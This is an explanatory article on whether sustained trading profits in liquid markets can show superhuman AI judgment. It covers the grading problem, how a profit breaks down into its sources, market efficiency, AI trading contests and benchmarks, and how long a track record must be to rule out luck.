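# Sustained profit against liquid markets as evidence of superhuman AI judgment

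## Why judge an AI by its trading profits?

In a profit test, an AI system trades real or simulated money on a financial market, and lasting gains count as evidence of good judgment about the future. In 2025 and 2026, companies and university groups ran such tests on shares, currencies and cryptocurrencies. Some of the interest is commercial, and the rest comes from a problem in AI research. If an AI's judgment becomes superhuman, meaning better than that of the best human experts and teams, it is unclear who could check it.

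### The grading problem

Most tests of AI need an answer key. A computer can supply one for arithmetic, but the key for questions of judgment usually comes from experts. Relying on experts works well as long as they know more than the AI.

Suppose an AI puts the chance that a merger will collapse at 30%, and three experienced bankers put it at 10%. A test that uses the bankers' estimate as the answer key will count the difference as an error, even if the AI knows more than they do and should be rewarded for disagreeing. The score therefore doesn't show whether the AI's judgment is better or worse than the bankers'. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes humans in this position as "poor proxies for ground truth" (the correct answers).

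Recent work on expert grading runs into this limit even when it succeeds. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes AI judges that rate political content for neutrality and the quality of its sources. The judges matched the experts' consensus about as well as the experts matched one another. That is a good result if the aim is to copy experts cheaply, but a judge with better insight than the experts would have scored lower. Better human graders raise the limit but don't remove it. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the AI company Thinking Machines found that labels from non-experts were often wrong, so it sent the contested examples to investment professionals, whose own mistakes then set the limit.

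Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, and they have several partial solutions. Fluri and colleagues look for contradictions, which a human can spot without knowing the right answer. They found a chess engine giving opposite valuations to equivalent boards, and the language model GPT-4 forecasting that a sports record would get better and then worse again. But a model can be completely consistent and still be wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy from the options that experts rule out. Experts can often rule out a wrong option when they can't name the right one, but the method still depends on their exclusions being correct. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading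 AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### What a market offers instead

Judging an AI by its trades doesn't require an expert to grade its answers. If a trader believes that a share selling at $50 is worth $55, he buys it, which pushes the price up and adds some of his knowledge to the price. Thousands of people do this every day, each with different knowledge. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that combining knowledge this way is far more powerful than a majority vote, and that very few people can predict tomorrow's price better than a well-traded market. Economists call a market efficient with respect to particular information when prices already reflect it, so that trading on it earns nothing beyond the reward for bearing risk.

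Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses liquid markets to explain what a very capable mind would look like from outside. Its article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an efficient agent as one whose errors you cannot systematically predict, and gives short-term share prices as the closest example in human experience. According to the article, anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% moves in large American companies a month ahead is mistaken. The profit test builds on this scepticism. If nobody should be able to make such predictions reliably, an AI that keeps making them needs an explanation, and superior judgment is one possibility.

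Chen and Pu (2026) make the fullest case for markets as a test in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, calling them a "uniquely demanding laboratory" for three reasons. First, the outcome is clear, because a share goes up or down. Second, the price already reflects the beliefs of millions of participants, many of them well-funded professionals. Third, the information is unreliable, because managers put a good face on bad news and promoters talk up shares they own. To profit under these conditions, an AI has to sort good evidence from bad.

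A model also cannot have memorised tomorrow's prices, as it might have memorised an exam paper. Beating the market is difficult even for professional investors. Tang (2025) cites data showing that about 86% of actively managed funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 over ten years.

### Taking a profit apart

In a good year almost anyone who holds shares makes money, so the size of a profit alone is weak evidence of good judgment. Finance has terms for the different sources of a profit. Suppose an AI starts the year with $100,000, buys shares in thirty large American companies, and ends the year with $118,000.

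The benchmark return is what a trader would have earned by passively holding a comparable portfolio. If a fund holding all the large American companies returned 10% that year, the AI is $8,000 ahead of its benchmark.

Some of that lead may not come from choosing good companies. A factor exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding the whole market or a known style, such as growth stocks or recent winners. Suppose the AI's shares typically move 1.2% when the market moves 1%, and have 0.4 times the exposure to recent winners that a full bet on that style would have. Analysts estimate these sensitivities by regression, using many daily or monthly returns. Suppose also that recent winners beat recent losers by 5 percentage points over the year, and that cash in a risk-free account earned 4%. The $18,000 then breaks down as follows.

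| Source of the gain | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free interest | 4% | $4,000 |
| Exposure to the whole market | 1.2 × (10% − 4%) | $7,200 |
| Exposure to recent winners | 0.4 × 5% | $2,000 |
| Alpha | 18% − 4% − 7.2% − 2% | $4,800 |

Alpha is the $4,800 that remains after the subtraction. An investor with no opinion about any company could have earned the other $13,200 with cheap index products and a little borrowing, so only the $4,800 might reflect skill. That figure also depends on which factors the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out a style that did well that year, the alpha will include the return from that style.

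The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility (the typical size of the swings in return), stated per year. If the AI's portfolio had a volatility of 20%, its ratio is (18 − 4) / 20, or 0.7. An index fund with a volatility of 15% has a ratio of (10 − 4) / 15, or 0.4. A trader who borrows at the risk-free rate to double every position doubles both the return above that rate and the volatility, so the ratio stays the same. The alpha doubles, though, which is one reason to look at both measures.

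It matters where the AI trades. In a liquid market, a trader can buy or sell large amounts quickly with little effect on the price. An order for $100,000 of shares in a giant company barely moves the price. The same order in a tiny company might push the price up while the AI buys and down while it sells, which could wipe out the $4,800.

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past prices, which is quick and cheap but has a particular flaw when an AI model makes the decisions. As the investment strategist Klement (2026) explains in *AI cannot pick stocks*, a model has trained on more or less everything public from its training period, so testing it on those same years lets it indirectly "know the future". A live trial avoids this because the AI has to record its decisions before the outcomes occur. The trial can use real money or a paper portfolio, which is a record of trades at real prices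 with no money behind them. Chen and Pu ran a live trial in which, each trading day from April 2025, their AI searched the web and scored about 1,000 American companies from −5 to 5. They then calculated that a portfolio of the 20 top-scored shares would have had a positive alpha.

### Who proposed the test

An early proposal to judge AI by the money it makes used online retail rather than trading. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, wanted to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the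 marketing, while a human opened the bank account and signed the papers. Suleyman stated that the test measured what a machine can do, not whether it is intelligent. He also thought there should probably be a pause before anyone put such a system to work.

Profit in that test is a reward for getting things done, and the owner of an online shop can get rich without out-predicting anyone. By January 2026, at least one short version of the test omitted the retail platform. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, a brief item for the news app Inshorts, quotes Suleyman asking only that the AI make the money "legally". That wording would allow the AI to trade or gamble at a casino. A gambler who stakes the whole $100,000 on a fair bet at nine to one passes the test one time in ten. If ten AIs try it on independent bets, the chance that at least one passes is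 about 65%.

The start-up Nof1 brought the idea to financial markets in October 2025 with Alpha Arena, a public contest in which six leading language models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency derivatives. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 argued that fixed exams soon enter training data and stop measuring much. It chose real money because paper trading leaves out the practical difficulties of executing trades and "real counterparties trying to outsmart them". The founder, Jay Azhang, made larger claims, calling markets "the ultimate test of intelligence" in a quote published in Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws*. When a later season opened, Azhang said in a post carried by ForkLog that most benchmarks test knowledge and that the goal here was "to test judgement". The company was more careful in its write-up, where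 it expected none of the models to do well and warned that early success might be luck. Most of the systems lost money, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported.

Other groups built similar contests around the same time. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) set up a continuous live benchmark across several markets because earlier studies had covered short periods and few assets and relied on unverified data. In HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, about ten models traded currencies live under identical conditions.

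By July 2026 some people were treating profit as the expected sign that AI had overtaken human forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that this moment would look like AIs making "crazy profits" on prediction markets (exchanges for bets on events) and comfortably beating the stock market. Start-up founders were telling him about such gains, and he believed them. But he also explained how a bot could make that money without forecasting better than the best humans.

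### From profit to trust

A trading record justifies confidence in an AI's judgment on other questions only if six claims hold: the AI made a profit, the profit was not luck, it was not compensation for taking risk, it came from judgment, that judgment is better than any human's, and the AI therefore deserves trust on questions outside the market. Each claim can be false even when all the earlier ones are true. If someone is certain of the profit and gives each of the other five claims an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, they should give the whole chain about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

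The obvious worry is that trading profits come from luck. Bitcoin Magazine pointed out that the early Alpha Arena charts looked much like a random walk, the path a series of dice throws would trace, and that with enough traders on Wall Street, somebody will be lucky for twenty years running. Traders cannot easily tell whether their own profits come from luck or skill. Spitznagel (2026), in *I Let an AI Test My Life's Work*, describes how a retired portfolio manager used an AI to test a career-long strategy and found no edge over chance.

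A profit can be too large and too steady to be luck and still be compensation for taking risk. Arbital's example is a trader who earns a regular income by selling options, in effect insuring other people against large price moves, until one large move erases all the gains. Borrowing to invest can have a similar effect. The hedge fund Situational Awareness, run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was up 439% for the year at the end of June 2026. It then lost 65% in three months, which Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) attributes to heavily leveraged investments in AI companies. According to *三季度巨亏65%后，“AI股神”仍极度看多* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, $100 in the fund at the start of the year had become about $539 by June and about $189 by September. That is still a gain of 88.5% in nine months, and Aschenbrenner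 may well have seen something that others missed. But the June return reflected both the size of the bet and any foresight behind it, and no one could have separated the two from the total return alone.

Even profit that survives a proper adjustment for risk may owe little to good forecasting. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which proposes scoring AI forecasters on their stated probabilities, argues that profit and loss mixes accuracy with market timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Alexander adds that profit can also reflect speed and diligence. A human might need hours to find one mispriced contract and can then put only a few thousand dollars into it, whereas a bot can go through hundreds of markets a week and make easy profits that no person had time to find.

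Sustained profit is weaker evidence of superhuman judgment than of good judgment, because an AI can beat a market without beating every human in it. If 86% of funds trailed the index over ten years, roughly 14% did not, and humans ran those. Alexander thinks the best human forecasters probably beat the stock market too. An AI that does the same has shown that it is comparable to them, but it would have to be compared with them to show that it is better. It may also be hard to do much better than they do. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is chance that no forecaster can remove.

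More trading data helps rule out luck and, to some extent, risk-taking as explanations for an AI's profits. It does much less to show that skill in markets carries over to other subjects. Chen and Pu are confident that it does, writing that an AI that can extract useful information from markets has abilities that "generalise far beyond finance". Alexander is less sure about questions that are long-term, society-wide or simply strange. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's own movement had just put its money and energy into bringing such a treaty about. Alexander kept hoping and decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at, while admitting that this was "a bad look".

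## What does beating a market price show about judgment?

To beat a price, a trader has to find something the price leaves out. The difficulty depends on how much the price already reflects, which is the subject of the efficient market hypothesis. In a 1970 review, the economist Eugene Fama set out three forms of the hypothesis, which differ in what information prices are supposed to reflect.

The weak form covers past prices, so if it is true, nobody can profit by studying charts. The semi-strong form covers everything public, including company accounts, news reports and official statistics. The strong form covers private information as well, so even a director who knew about a secret merger couldn't profit from trading on it. Few economists take the strong form literally, and laws against insider trading would have little purpose if it were true.

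The semi-strong form matters most for judging an AI. An AI that profits using the same filings and news as everyone else has apparently drawn better conclusions from shared evidence, which is a large part of what people mean by judgment. Profiting from leaked merger documents doesn't show this, because other traders lack that information.

An efficient price can still turn out wrong. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) describes an efficient price as an unbiased estimate of an asset's true value, with completely random errors. If contracts priced at 70 cents pay out 70% of the time, and no available information would have helped a trader identify the ones that fail, those prices are efficient even though 30% of the contracts end up worthless.

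### The fair reward for risk

Fama's review also discussed what economists now call the joint hypothesis problem. To show that a trader earned excess profit, an analyst needs a model of how markets reward risk. Every test of excess profit therefore tests both whether prices are efficient and whether the model is correct. Profit above what the model predicts could mean that prices are inefficient or that the model is wrong.

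The AI in the earlier example had $4,800 of alpha left after the analyst subtracted the profit explained by its exposure to the market and to recent winners. Someone who believes in efficient markets can reply that the AI's thirty companies shared a risk the analyst's model omitted, such as vulnerability to a credit crisis that didn't happen that year. The $4,800 would then be payment for bearing that risk. Another good year wouldn't settle the argument, because both explanations predict one. The same objection applies to other factor regressions on AI traders. The economist Richard Roll argued that even the simplest model of risk can't be tested properly, because it refers to a portfolio of all the wealth in the world, including people's future earnings, which nobody can observe.

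How much the choice of risk model matters depends on the size and speed of the profit. If shares fairly earn 10% a year, the fair reward for holding them for one trading day is about 0.04%. If a trader averages 1% on positions held for a day, a better risk model is unlikely to explain the difference, unless the trades carry a small chance of ruin. But if a portfolio beats its benchmark by 3% a year, economists could argue for decades about whether the extra return is a reward for risk.

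### Why some profit is normal

Even with a perfect model of risk, some traders should make money. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices cannot reflect all information if information costs money to gather. If prices did, anyone could get the benefit of the research for free by looking at the price, and the people who had paid for it would never recover their costs. They would stop doing research, and prices would lose their information. A single trader who then paid for research could make a great deal of money, so research would start again.

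The market settles between these extremes, where prices reveal much but not all of what researchers find, and the gains from trading on research roughly cover its cost. This requires some people to trade for unrelated reasons, such as selling shares to buy a house. Otherwise everyone else could work out the researchers' findings from the price.

On this account, some profit is the normal return on research. A fund that manages $100 million and spends $1 million a year on analysts has to beat its benchmark by 1% before those costs to match it after them. The same reasoning applies to an AI, but its research may cost much less, which would let it profit from pricing errors too small to justify paying an analyst to find them.

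### Profit and accuracy

Traders make money from their disagreements with the price, so a profit measures what their judgment adds to the price rather than their overall accuracy. Simple algebra shows how much the two can differ.

Take a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. Let p be its price and q a trader's forecast, both read as probabilities, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the trader buys contracts in proportion to the disagreement with the price, d = q − p, and sells when d is negative. Each contract bought gains y − p, so the expected profit is proportional to E[d(y − p)], where E is the average over many bets.

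The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. The trader's improvement over the price on one event is (p − y)² − (q − y)². Replacing q with p + d and multiplying out gives 2d(y − p) − d², so on average:

Brier improvement over the price = 2E[d(y − p)] − E[d²]

The first term is twice the profit term. The second is a penalty for the size of the disagreements, which doesn't reduce trading profit. If E[d(y − p)] is 0.01 and E[d²] is 0.04, the trader makes money, but the improvement is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, so the trader's Brier score is 0.02 worse than the price's.

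Those figures describe a trader who is right about which way the price is wrong but overestimates by how much. Suppose the price is 50%, the trader says 70%, and such events happen 55% of the time. The trader pays 50 cents for contracts worth 55 cents on average and gains 5 cents on each. But 70% is further from the truth than 50%, so the trader's Brier score is worse, at 0.27 compared with 0.25 for the price. Before trading costs, the trader can profit just by being right on average about which way the price is wrong. To be more accurate than the price, the trader must also disagree with it by less than twice the price's actual error. In this example the price is off by 5 points and the trader disagrees by 20, which is four times the error.

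The profit still shows that the trader knew something the price didn't reflect. Moving the price a quarter of the way towards the trader's forecast would have given 55%, which is more accurate than either the price or the forecast. So a profitable AI can help correct market prices even when its own probabilities are poor. But someone who asked this AI a question that had no market price would get the uncorrected 70%.

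Hubáček and Šír prove that a trader can profit systematically even with a model that is much less accurate than the market, provided the model's errors differ from the market's. If both make the same mistakes, the model agrees with the price wherever the price is wrong, so it identifies no profitable bets. If their errors are unrelated, and stakes are again proportional to d, the expected profit equals the average squared error of the price, however large the model's own errors are. Larger model errors do make the results noisier, so the profit takes longer to show. Hubáček and Šír explain that the trader can choose which quotes to accept, while a market maker must continuously offer to buy and sell and loses money on any quote that is badly wrong. Most of their calculations leave out the gap between buying and selling prices, which in practice would reduce the profit.

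A failure to make money is weak evidence of bad judgment, especially in a market where prices are accurate. Suppose a contract costs 70 cents and the true chance is exactly 70%. A perfect judge would estimate 70%, find nothing worth buying or selling, and earn nothing, just like an AI that never considered the question. If the judge reached 70% without seeing the price, it matched the combined knowledge of everyone in the market, which would be remarkable. That accuracy would count on a benchmark such as ForecastBench, which scores AI forecasts against outcomes, but not on a profit test.

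### How much to bet

The analysis so far assumes that stakes are proportional to the gap between the trader's forecast and the market price, and small enough that losses never threaten the trader's capital. The same forecasts can produce a different result under a different staking rule. The best-known rule is the Kelly criterion, which sets each bet at the fraction of wealth that maximises long-run growth if the bettor's forecast is right. For a contract with price p and a higher forecast q, the fraction is (q − p)/(1 − p).

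*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that if a Kelly bettor gives an event probability q when the market price is p, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. The logarithm of wealth therefore grows by exactly the difference between the bettor's log score and the price's, where the log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A Kelly bettor's wealth thus tracks accuracy relative to the price, and a bettor who is less accurate than the price on this measure goes broke.

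The exaggerating trader, who forecasts 70% when the price is 50%, has a Kelly fraction of 40% and so bets 40% of their money each time. The trader gains 40% in 55% of cases and loses 40% in the others, an average return of 4% per bet. But equal percentage gains and losses compound to a net loss, and the typical fortune shrinks by about 4.4% per bet, leaving about 1% of it after 100 bets. If the trader bets a quarter as much each time, the typical fortune grows by 65% over the same 100 bets. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that betting a quarter of the Kelly amount is equivalent to moving one's forecast three quarters of the way to the market's, which in this case gives the correct 55%.

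If everyone in a market bets by the Kelly rule, the price is provably the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth, and money moves towards those who have forecast well. A trader who starts with 1% of the money can beat the price by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, in total log score, no matter how many events follow. Real traders don't all bet this way, but the result helps explain why a price can be hard to beat even when most traders are mediocre forecasters.

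### Forecasters and investors in the M6 competition

The algebra shows that good forecasting and good trading need not go together. The M6 competition measured how often they did among people who were trying to do both. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports on 226 teams that competed for $300,000 in prizes between March 2022 and early 2023. The contest covered 50 large American companies and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. In each of twelve rounds, the teams gave the probability that each asset's return over the next four weeks would rank in the top fifth of the hundred, the next fifth, and so on. They also submitted a portfolio for the same period, which could include short positions (bets that a price will fall). The organisers scored the forecasts for accuracy and the portfolios by return divided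 by volatility.

Both benchmarks were deliberately simple. The forecasting benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth, and the investment benchmark held all hundred assets in equal amounts. Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark and 47 beat the investment benchmark. Eleven beat both, which is the number to expect if the two results were independent (23.3% of 28.8% of 163 is 11). Among the 138 teams that submitted forecasts of their own, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04.

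Part of the explanation is that most teams were bad at turning forecasts into portfolios. Makridakis and colleagues modelled the risks of the hundred assets and used the model to build new portfolios from the teams' forecasts. For the ten best forecasters, the average ratio of return to risk rose from 0.23 to 0.87, so their original portfolios had not made full use of their forecasts. For the ten best investors, it fell from 2.05 to 0.65. Most of those investors' success therefore didn't come from the forecasts they had submitted, and the organisers found little evidence of superior insight behind their returns.

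The M6 contest probably understates the link between forecasting and investing skill, because the organisers gave separate prizes for each and a team could ignore one of them. Many teams also lost interest, and 39 of the 163 submitted only once, at the start. An AI that has to trade on its own forecasts would presumably show a stronger link. Still, choosing the best investors in M6 would have been no better a way to find the best forecasters than choosing teams at random.

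Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, doubts that the investment rankings measured skill. He tested whether every team could have had the same expected ratio of return to risk and found a p-value of 0.926, meaning that, if so, chance would produce differences at least as large as the observed ones about 93% of the time. Some teams may still have had skill, since in his simulations even a team with nearly twice the market's expected ratio had only a 15% chance of finishing in the top ten.

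He also found that teams could improve their chances of winning without knowing anything about the assets. Most teams bet mainly on rising prices, so a team that took many short positions would finish near the top or the bottom. In one simulation, this tactic raised a team's chance of first place from 0.6% to 1.9% but worsened its expected result. The real rankings fit this pattern. Teams with more short positions than the median took 24 of the 25 top-five places in the quarterly and overall tables. The winner of the combined prize for forecasting and investing named the approach in the title of its account, *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (2024). A contest between AI traders that rewards only the top places gives their developers the same reason to gamble.

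### Trading with tomorrow's newspaper

Another way to separate the two skills is to give traders an advantage and see how they use it. Around 2024 the investment firm Elm Wealth gave 120 adults with financial training $50 each and showed them fifteen old front pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, with all mentions of market movements blacked out. For each page, the players could bet on or against American shares and long-term government bonds as if it were the day before publication, and they could borrow to enlarge their bets. On average they broke even, and about one in six lost everything.

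*Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (Bell, Haghani and White, June 2026) reports how four AI models did when they played the same game with an imaginary $1 million. The standard version of Claude predicted the market's direction correctly 60.7% of the time and finished with an average of $2.6 million. Gemini was right 42.3% of the time and lost half its money. All four made very large bets, with average share positions of about 7 to 12 times their wealth.

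The more capable versions show the effect of bet size most clearly. Gemini's version was right 55.3% of the time and returned 8.3% per turn on average, but it still lost 47% of its money. Its returns had a standard deviation of 53%. Compound growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, so Gemini's compound growth was about −6% per turn. The Elm team then told the models to read its book on how much to invest and had them play again.

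| Model | Correct direction, before and after reading | Average share bet, as a multiple of wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 67.9%, then 65.3% | 5.2, then 1.7 | $3.34 million, then $1.37 million |
| ChatGPT | 62.6%, then 61.5% | 6.1, then 1.1 | $2.76 million, then $1.20 million |
| Gemini | 55.3%, then 57.9% | 14.6, then 3.3 | $0.53 million, then $1.30 million |

The models' final wealth changed enormously between the two games, although their ability to read the news hardly changed. In the second game, Gemini finished ahead of ChatGPT despite being right less often. Someone judging the models' understanding of the news by their final wealth would have ranked them differently in each game.

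How well the models read the news is less certain, because they all came out in 2025 or later and may have memorized how markets moved between 2008 and 2022, a common weakness of backtests. Bell and colleagues told the models to use only general knowledge and reasoning, and monitored the written reasoning of every model except Grok. This would catch a model that explicitly tried to recall the date, but a memorized outcome can also influence a model's decision without appearing in its written reasoning. No page in the game came from after the models' training, so memorization could have affected any of the results.

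The models can't have had perfect recall, because on a day when shares rose 2.7%, three of the four standard models bet on a fall on average. Partial recall could still account for some of their success, which was modest. Each model played the same fifteen days about ten times and bet in much the same way each time, so its score rests on roughly thirty separate predictions. Someone guessing at random would get 60% or more of thirty predictions right about one time in five. The Elm team's conclusion that Claude and ChatGPT are about as good as expert traders at judging direction may be correct, but it needs to be tested on newspapers that the models can't have seen.

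### Predicting how the market reacts

*Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Levy, 2026) avoids the memory problem by testing AI in real time. Koijen and Levy presented the test at a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research in July 2026. When a company announces its earnings, an AI reads the transcript of the call with investors and predicts how the share price responds around the announcement, after allowing for movements in the wider market. American companies make more than 2,000 such announcements each quarter, so results accumulate quickly. The University of Chicago's *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves* describes a trial of three leading models on nearly 2,000 announcements from late 2025.

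The traditional predictor, the difference between reported earnings and what analysts expected (the "earnings surprise"), explains about 5% of the variation in same-day price movements. Decades of further research have raised that to about 8%. Adding the AI models' predictions raised the share explained to between 11% and 16%. Koijen and Levy then used automatic methods to rewrite a model's instructions based on its mistakes, and the best result reached about 19%.

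The models had given good news too much weight, and one set of rewritten instructions directed them to assume that good results were already "priced in". A company with record profits and 20% growth had usually just done what investors expected. This is the distinction between q and d again. A good opinion of the company is not enough for a trader, who needs to know how the news compares with the expectations already reflected in the price. These instructions mostly corrected the models' general optimism and did little to help them tell one announcement from another. A second method, which built up a detailed rulebook from past errors, produced most of the improvement.

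A high score on this benchmark would still not be a trading profit. Koijen and Levy measure how well an AI explains a price movement around the time of the announcement, and much of that movement may be over by the time an AI has read the full transcript. The benchmark also treats the market's initial reaction as the correct answer. If investors panic over a harmless remark and the share price recovers a week later, an AI that recognised the remark as harmless loses points, although a trader who acted on the same view would have made money.

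## How long must a trading record be to rule out luck?

The AI that turned $100,000 into $118,000 in the earlier example had an alpha of 4.8%. Suppose the part of its return that the factors don't explain has a volatility of 8% a year. A trader with no skill and the same volatility would earn an alpha at least that high in about 27% of years, so a single year is very weak evidence of skill.

The required length of the record depends on the ratio of the two numbers, 4.8 / 8, or 0.6, which analysts call an information ratio. This ratio resembles the Sharpe ratio but uses returns above a benchmark, which here includes the AI's factor exposures.

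### The basic rule

Suppose a trader beats the benchmark by μ a year on average, with a volatility of σ. After T years the expected lead is μT. The volatility of the lead grows more slowly, because good and bad years partly cancel. If the years are independent, their variances add up to σ²T, which makes the volatility σ√T. Dividing the lead by its volatility gives the t-statistic, which measures how far a result is from what an unskilled trader would get on average:

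t ≈ μT / (σ√T) = information ratio × √T

To double t, a record has to be four times as long. Measuring returns more often doesn't help much, because the average daily return is about 1/252 of the yearly average and daily volatility is 1/√252 of yearly volatility, so a year of daily returns gives the same t as the yearly figures.

An unskilled trader gets a t above 1.645 one time in twenty, which is the usual 5% threshold. A skilled trader's t also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1. If the record is just long enough for the expected t to reach 1.645, the trader passes only half the time. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a skill that is really there, and researchers often aim for 80%. That requires an expected t that is 0.84 above the threshold. The required number of years is therefore:

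T = ((z for the threshold + z for the power) / information ratio)²

| Information ratio | Years needed at the 5% threshold | Years needed at a threshold of t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 59 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The AI in the example, with its ratio of 0.6, would need a trading record of about 17 years. A three-month trial has 80% power only if the ratio is about 5 or more, and a two-week contest only if it is nearly 13 or more.

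Short trials also exaggerate the skill of the traders that pass. If the AI's true ratio is 0.6, it has about a 15% chance of passing a one-year test at the 5% threshold. To pass, it has to show a ratio of at least 1.645, nearly three times its true one.

A trader that passes the 5% test may have much less than a 95% chance of being skilled. Suppose 5 out of every 100 AI traders have real skill. A test with 80% power passes 4 of them and about 5 of the 95 unskilled traders, so fewer than half of those that pass are skilled. At a threshold of t = 3, which about one unskilled trader in 740 exceeds, the skilled share rises to 97% if the records are long enough to keep the power at 80%. The stricter threshold also makes sense when someone has picked the best of many traders.

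*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd) lists this confusion and ignoring a test's power among five common errors. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2019) encourages the confusion by calling one minus the p-value the "skill percentage". Every trader that passed the 5% test would have a skill percentage of at least 95%, even though most of them had no skill.

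### When returns are not independent

Analysts often convert a monthly Sharpe ratio into a yearly one by multiplying it by √12. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) showed that this is correct only in very special circumstances. In its examples, correlation between successive monthly returns inflated a hedge fund's yearly ratio by as much as 65%.

Such correlation can arise when a fund holds assets that rarely trade. The fund has to estimate their prices, and the estimates may lag behind events, so a sharp fall in value appears as several months of small losses. Because the monthly returns move in the same direction, annual returns vary more than you would expect from the small monthly changes.

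Suppose each month's return has a correlation of ρ with the previous month's, ρ² with the month before that, and so on. To get the correct yearly ratio, an analyst has to divide the √12 figure by

δ = √(1 + (2ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (1 − (1 − ρ¹²) / (12(1 − ρ))))

If ρ is 0.3, δ is 1.32. A trader with an apparent ratio of 1 then has a true ratio of 0.76 and needs a record of 10.9 years instead of 6.2. An error of 65% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5 and a required record of about 17 years. Benhamou and colleagues give the same formula but wrongly state that, when correlation is positive, the √12 rule understates the ratio rather than overstating it. The overstatement should be small for an AI that trades large companies' shares at daily closing prices, but it could be large for one that trades private loans or obscure tokens.

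Fat tails, meaning extreme returns that are more common than a bell curve predicts, also make the ratio harder to measure. If S is the monthly ratio, its estimate from n months has a variance of about (1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4) / n. Here γ₃ is the skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and γ₄ is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for fat tails. For a yearly ratio of 1, a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the record has to be about 1.7 times as long as with bell-curve returns to measure the ratio equally well. Bailey and López de Prado use this kind of calculation in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier* to derive a minimum length for a track record.

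The correction relies on the skewness observed in the record, so it fails if the large loss hasn't happened yet. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in 49 months out of 50 and loses 49% in the other. Its average return is zero, but 48% of its three-year records contain no losing month.

Volatility also tends to come in long spells. *Estimation errors of the Sharpe ratio for long-memory stochastic volatility models* (2006) proves that if these spells fade slowly enough, the error in an estimated Sharpe ratio shrinks more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. Because the extra error comes from measuring volatility, it mostly affects estimates of how large a trader's ratio is and matters less for testing whether the ratio is above zero. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive a formula for the estimated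 ratio's error under a standard model of changing volatility.

### Why many small bets help

A trader can prove a small skill sooner by betting more often. Eaton Vance's *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* explains this with roulette. When a player bets $1 on red, the casino expects to win 2.7 cents, and the result typically swings by about $1, so the ratio of expected gain to swing is 0.027. Over a million such bets, the expected gain is a million times larger but the swing is only a thousand times larger, so the ratio is 27.

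The investment researcher Richard Grinold applied the same reasoning to fund managers in 1989. Grinold's law, also known as the fundamental law of active management, is:

information ratio = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets per year)

Skill per bet is the correlation between the trader's forecasts and what happens. An AI that wins 54% of even-money bets has a skill of about 0.08. With one bet per trading day, its yearly ratio is 1.27 and it needs 3.8 years to pass the 5% test with 80% power. Making ten independent bets a day raises the ratio to 4 and shortens the time needed to less than five months. An AI that can follow thousands of companies at once might therefore demonstrate its skill much faster than an equally accurate human.

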